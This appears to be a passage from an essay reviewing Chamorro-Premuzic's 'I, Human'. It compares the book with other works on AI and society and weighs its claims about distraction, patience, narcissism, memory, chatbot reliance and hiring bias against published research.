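| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Superintelligence | Human extinction | An international halt to its development |

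The publisher's description, which O'Reilly carries, recommends "I, Human" to readers of Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*. The recommendation is marketing and doesn't show that Harari influenced the book. However, one Goodreads reader who read the two back to back found that they covered much of the same ground, except that Harari speculates about the future while Chamorro-Premuzic describes losses he thinks are already happening.

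Harari and Chamorro-Premuzic also respond differently to the idea that humans are predictable. Harari asks what would be left of democracy and individual choice if an algorithm knew people better than they know themselves. Chamorro-Premuzic agrees that free will is mostly an illusion, but he moves quickly to advice, such as watching a film that Netflix would never predict you'd watch. Harari's question is deeper, but his book is less useful for everyday decisions.

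*Futureproof* is the closest of the five to "I, Human", and it was published first. Roose warns of "machine drift", in which people let algorithms steer their choices until their preferences are no longer quite their own, and he advises readers to be surprising. Kirkus Reviews (2020) listed sustained attention, empathy and critical thinking among the skills he considers essential, and most of that list would fit into Chamorro-Premuzic's last chapter. Roose writes more about jobs, which Chamorro-Premuzic mostly sets aside. Readers of *Futureproof* will find much of the advice in "I, Human" familiar, though not the material on narcissism and personality.

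Vallor, like Chamorro-Premuzic, compares AI to a mirror, but she takes the comparison further. She argues that AI systems reflect patterns in what people have already done, so relying on them for guidance tends to repeat those patterns. People have to keep deciding what to become, and AI can't do that for them. The comparison fits her account better than his, because a mirror can harm people without amplifying anything if they mistake what they see for all they could be. She also expects more of the people who build AI, whereas he mostly asks users to behave differently.

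Chamorro-Premuzic's focus on users also separates him from Shoshana Zuboff, whose *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) he discusses in the book, according to CTech. Zuboff argued that companies that sell predictions have a reason to shape people's behavior, because the surest way to predict what someone will do is to influence it. His argument about profit is very similar. But she concluded that democracies need to restrain the companies with new laws, while he hopes that people will regulate themselves. If the incentive is as strong as they both think, Zuboff's remedy seems better matched to the problem, since putting down your phone doesn't change how the company makes money.

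So's book deals with chatbots, which "I, Human" largely missed. According to MIT News' *Are we outsourcing our thinking to AI*, which summarizes a New Scientist article, he draws on behavioral science and neuroscience to argue that chatbots can cause "cognitive atrophy". He is especially worried about students who get AI tools "before they've built their own cognitive foundations". This problem differs from a bad habit getting worse because these students haven't yet developed the skills.

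Chamorro-Premuzic has raised a similar concern about young workers. He told CTech that an experienced person can spot a chatbot's errors and has a record to prove her expertise, but that someone starting a career struggles to show that she adds anything. He also told People Matters that two minutes with ChatGPT is no substitute for three months or three years spent understanding something.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Chamorro-Premuzic about which danger matters most. They argue that developers don't know how to give a superintelligent AI the goals they intend, and that one with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Being more curious or less vain wouldn't protect anyone from that. Chamorro-Premuzic prefers to discuss what has already happened because no one has data on the future, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't wait for the data, because humanity wouldn't survive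 the first failure and so couldn't learn from it. Both dangers could be real, and evidence that feeds make people impatient wouldn't help us judge whether a superintelligence would be safe.

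## Does research support the book's main claims?

Research only partly supports the book's main claims. Experiments show that phones can disrupt concentration and that people often accept a chatbot's wrong answers. But long-term data don't show that people have become less attentive, less patient or more narcissistic.

On the World Economic Forum's podcast, Chamorro-Premuzic said there was "evidence to me" that AI had made people more distracted, impulsive, biased and narcissistic. For that to be true, people must have changed and AI must be part of the reason. Tests repeated over decades can show whether people have changed, but finding out why usually takes an experiment.

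### What distraction costs

Chamorro-Premuzic's figure of $650 billion a year predates much of the software he blames. In June 2008, IndustryWeek's *You're Wasting Your Time (and $650 Billion Dollars)* reported it as the technology research firm Basex's estimate of what "information overload" cost the US economy. The concern then was mostly email, instant messages and the time people need to get back to work after an interruption.

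The column *Is it Too Late to Pay Attention?* (Needle, 2007) shows how the firm reached its previous estimate. Basex used surveys from 2005 to estimate that interruptions took up 28% of the working day, or 28 billion hours a year, and valued each hour at $21, for a total of $588 billion. This calculation assumes that people would otherwise have spent all those hours working. By the end of 2008 Basex had raised its estimate to $900 billion, as Needle (2008) reported in *Information Overload Costs U.S. $900B*. Distraction is unlikely to have grown by half in two years, so the method was probably unreliable.

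In 2012 the $650 billion figure reappeared in an infographic from a website called Learn Stuff, this time as the cost of social media at work. CBS News doubted the estimate in *Does social media really kill productivity?*, arguing that people who couldn't check Facebook would smoke, gossip or run errands instead. Management Study Guide, a business education site, converts the figure to $4,500 per worker. This implies about 144 million workers, roughly everyone who had a job in the United States at the time, including people who can't easily use social media on the job, such as bus drivers and surgeons.

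Management Study Guide credits the figure to The Economist, and the World Economic Forum's *The modern workplace is hopelessly distracting* (2019) repeats the credit. This may come from a misunderstanding. Tom Standage, then the magazine's digital editor, mentioned the infographic in a 2013 newspaper article, *Social Networking in the 1600s*, but called it "questionable". His next sentence contains the phrase "weapons of mass distraction", which is also the title of Chamorro-Premuzic's chapter. The magazine's own article on the subject, *Are digital distractions harming labour productivity?*, called the evidence mixed.

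The 2025 journal review also credits The Economist, but gives the cost as 60% of GDP. US GDP was about $28 trillion in 2023, so 60% would be nearly $17 trillion, whereas $650 billion is about 2.3%. The 60% probably refers to something other than the cost. The World Economic Forum's interviewer took it to be knowledge workers' share of GDP. According to The Sector's *New research busts the myth of multitasking*, the book reports that 60 to 70% of workers said they were distracted at work.

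The 60% figure is a mistake, and the $650 billion figure comes from crude estimates that didn't measure the effect of AI. Chamorro-Premuzic's comparison with other costs is also hard to believe. He told The People Space that distraction costs 15 times as much as absenteeism, turnover and wellness combined. If so, those three cost about $43 billion in total, or less than $300 a year per American worker, yet replacing a single employee can cost thousands.

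A more recent estimate put the US loss from lost focus lower, at $468 billion a year. It came from a 2023 study that Dropbox, which sells software for organizing work, paid the research group Economist Impact to conduct. Dropbox had sponsored a similar study in 2020, for which the Economist Intelligence Unit (2022) counted noise and ordinary interruptions as distractions too. A researcher on the project told Fortune (2023) that the time people spent on distractions hadn't changed between the two studies. Three years is a short period, but the result doesn't suggest distraction was rapidly getting worse.

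### Attention

Chamorro-Premuzic's claim that multitasking lowers IQ by 10 points closely matches the publicity for a 2005 experiment that the psychologist Glenn Wilson ran for Hewlett-Packard. Wilson later complained about the coverage. He had tested only eight people, who temporarily did worse on problems while phones rang and emails arrived. The Sector presented the claim as new research by Chamorro-Premuzic.

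The evidence on whether attention has declined is much better. In *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?*, Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig (2023) combined results from 287 groups, totalling 21,291 people, who took the same test between 1990 and 2021. Test-takers get 20 seconds per line to cross out every d marked with two dashes, while ignoring other d's and all p's. Adults' concentration scores rose slightly over that period, and children's showed no clear change.

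Children made more errors and showed signs of working faster, which the researchers interpret as a more impulsive way of taking the test. Of the study's findings, these best fit the book. But the children's extra errors and the adults' gains both disappeared when the researchers used a method less sensitive to unusual samples, and neither appeared when they analyzed German-speaking countries alone. It is safer to conclude that attention didn't collapse than that it improved.

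The study can't isolate the effect of AI. It measured technology use by the share of each country's population that had been online in the past three months, which doesn't distinguish an hour of email from a day of video feeds. Its ten-minute paper test also measures how well people can concentrate, not how often they do with a phone beside them. *Is the economy suffering from the crisis of attention?* (Nixon, 2017) cites a 2013 survey which found that people checked their phones 150 times a day, half the figure Chamorro-Premuzic now gives. If both figures are right, people's phone habits have changed a great deal while their ability to concentrate has not.

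An experiment on phones gives him stronger support. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones Improves Sustained Attention, Mental Health, and Subjective Well-Being*, recruited 467 people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and use a computer. Their sustained attention improved by about as much as it typically declines over ten years of aging, even though many didn't keep the block on the whole time.

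This is evidence that phones cause some of the problem, though the block cut off maps and news sites as well as recommendation algorithms. It is also encouraging, because if attention can recover this much in two weeks, the damage is probably not very severe.

### Patience

In the published excerpt, Chamorro-Premuzic worries that people's capacity to "wait and delay gratification" counts for little in the AI age. Psychologists have measured that capacity in young children since the 1960s with the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one treat now or wait for two.

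Protzko (2020), in *Kids These Days!*, analyzed fifty years of results and found that children had become better at waiting, by about a fifth of a standard deviation per decade. In a poll of 260 specialists in cognitive development, 84% thought children were getting worse or staying the same, according to an early version of the abstract that the blog Wash Park Prophet (2017) reproduced.

Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *Cohort Effects in Children's Delay of Gratification*, found the same trend toward longer waits. Pinker, in *Kids Today Are Actually More Patient Than Kids 50 Years Ago*, reports that preschoolers in the 2000s waited about seven minutes on average, compared with six in the 1980s and five in the 1960s. The 2000s group had 540 children, at preschools associated with two universities, so they may not be typical. Carlson and colleagues also surveyed 354 American adults, who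 generally expected today's children to give in sooner than earlier generations.

These results count against the idea that modern life in general has destroyed patience, but less strongly against a claim about recommendation algorithms. Children tested in the 2000s took the test before short-video feeds existed, and Chamorro-Premuzic isn't writing mainly about preschoolers. It's also unknown why children improved. Carlson suggested nutrition and economic growth as possible reasons, while the British Psychological Society's summary of Protzko's work leaves the cause to future research.

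### Narcissism

The idea that narcissism is rising was popular well before "I, Human". In an analysis of 16,475 US college students, scores on a standard questionnaire, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, rose between 1982 and 2006. Writers began to talk about a "narcissism epidemic".

*A Farewell to the Narcissism Epidemic?* (Oberleiter, Stickel and Pietschnig, 2024), a far larger analysis, found no such epidemic. It combined scores on the same questionnaire from 546,225 people in 55 countries between 1982 and 2023. Scores fell overall. Among US students who took the standard 40-item version, they fell by about 0.05 points a year, or roughly two points over the period. The worldwide decline was steeper, partly because later years included more studies from Europe and Asia, where people score lower.

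The researchers also found that US students' narcissism scores barely changed until 2017 and then fell sharply until 2022. Recommendation algorithms were spreading quickly in those years, so if they were making students much more narcissistic, scores should have risen.

Scores for entitlement, which Chamorro-Premuzic particularly complains about, rose slightly, which gives his argument some support. Scores for exploiting other people also rose slightly, while vanity and exhibitionism stayed about the same. But only about 75 of the 1,621 samples had these separate scores, and Oberleiter and colleagues are unsure how much these results mean.

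They also discuss the possibility that social media reduces narcissism. Someone who scrolls through other people's flattering holiday photos may feel worse about her own life. The opposite happens in Chamorro-Premuzic's story about the cat's breakfast, where users post trivia and get applause. Both could happen, even to the same person on different days, but for narcissism to rise, the effect of the applause would have to be larger on average.

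The decline doesn't prove that social media is harmless, because scores might have fallen further without it. Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel (2018), in *Narcissism and Social Networking Behavior*, combined 57 studies and found that more narcissistic people use social networks somewhat more. But that may be because narcissistic people enjoy posting, not because posting makes people narcissistic. Narcissism questionnaires also ask people about themselves, so they could miss a change in behavior. For example, a modest person may now post selfies because all her friends do.

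### Memory, thinking and curiosity

The excerpt's claim that instant Googling harms memory has some support. In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had people type trivia into a computer. Those who thought the computer would erase the trivia remembered more of it than those who thought the computer would save it. Another team later failed to reproduce a different experiment from the same paper. Even if the effect is real, it may be sensible not to memorize what you can easily look up.

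*Searching for Explanations* (Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil, 2015) tests something closer to what Chamorro-Premuzic calls "delusions of expertise". People who had just looked up things like how a zipper works online rated themselves better able to explain unrelated subjects. This is good evidence that search engines can make people overconfident, at least briefly.

Research on generative AI came after the book, and the best-known study is one of the weaker ones. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no help. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions. In the first session, 15 of its 18 members couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

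The quotation result is striking, but people tend to remember less of an essay they didn't fully write. Lower brain activity while software does most of a task isn't evidence of lasting harm either. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which they swapped methods, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of months of use.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School report larger experiments, with 1,372 participants. They gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and let them consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of the chatbot's answers "cognitive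 surrender". Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced but didn't eliminate it.

Based on those numbers, people do better on average with the chatbot as long as it is right more than three times in eight. Current models are right far more often than that on such puzzles. So surrendering to the chatbot may be a good way to get answers, and Chamorro-Premuzic's stronger argument is that people who do so won't learn to think for themselves.

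Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practiced math with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice than students without AI, and about the same on the exam.

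AI can also help people learn more. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared lessons from a carefully designed AI tutor with well-taught classes for 194 Harvard physics students. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor in less time. Harvard students may be unusually motivated, and the trial covered only two lessons, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI inevitably makes people intellectually lazy.

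These experiments are about memory, reasoning and learning. None of them measured whether people become less curious after years of getting instant answers, which is what Chamorro-Premuzic claims in the curiosity chapter.

### Predictability

None of these studies tests the claim that AI makes people more predictable, either. Chamorro-Premuzic bases it mostly on the limited choices that apps offer and on companies' commercial incentives. A proper test would follow the same people for several years and use the same forecasting method throughout, so that better software couldn't explain better forecasts. It would also include choices people make away from the apps.

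The nearest evidence is about writing. *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories. Readers thought the stories were better when the writers had received ideas from a chatbot, but those stories were also more alike. This shows that a shared tool can make people's work more similar while they use it, but not that their work would stay more similar without it.

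### Bias in hiring

A large field experiment supports Chamorro-Premuzic's hope that AI could improve hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines, randomly assigning some to an AI interviewer and others to a human one. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job, and 17% more likely to still be in it after a month. They were also about half as likely to report gender discrimination.

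This result is better than Chamorro-Premuzic claimed in 2024, when he said the benefits so far were mostly in cost and speed. However, the study concerns entry-level jobs, where it is fairly easy to see who does well, and it tests AI as an interviewer rather than as a judge of candidates.

The evidence is less favorable when AI evaluates people. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An et al., 2025) reports that five language models, given about 361,000 invented résumés to score, gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men than to white men with similar qualifications. Amazon's abandoned tool had marked women down, but removing that bias would not have made these models fair.

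People may not correct such biases when they have the final say. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified white and non-white candidates, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, people chose both groups at about the same rate. When the recommendations were severely biased toward either group, people followed them up to 90% of the time. Chamorro-Premuzic blames biased hiring software on the culture that produced its data, but in this experiment biased recommendations led people to make biased choices they hadn't made on their own.
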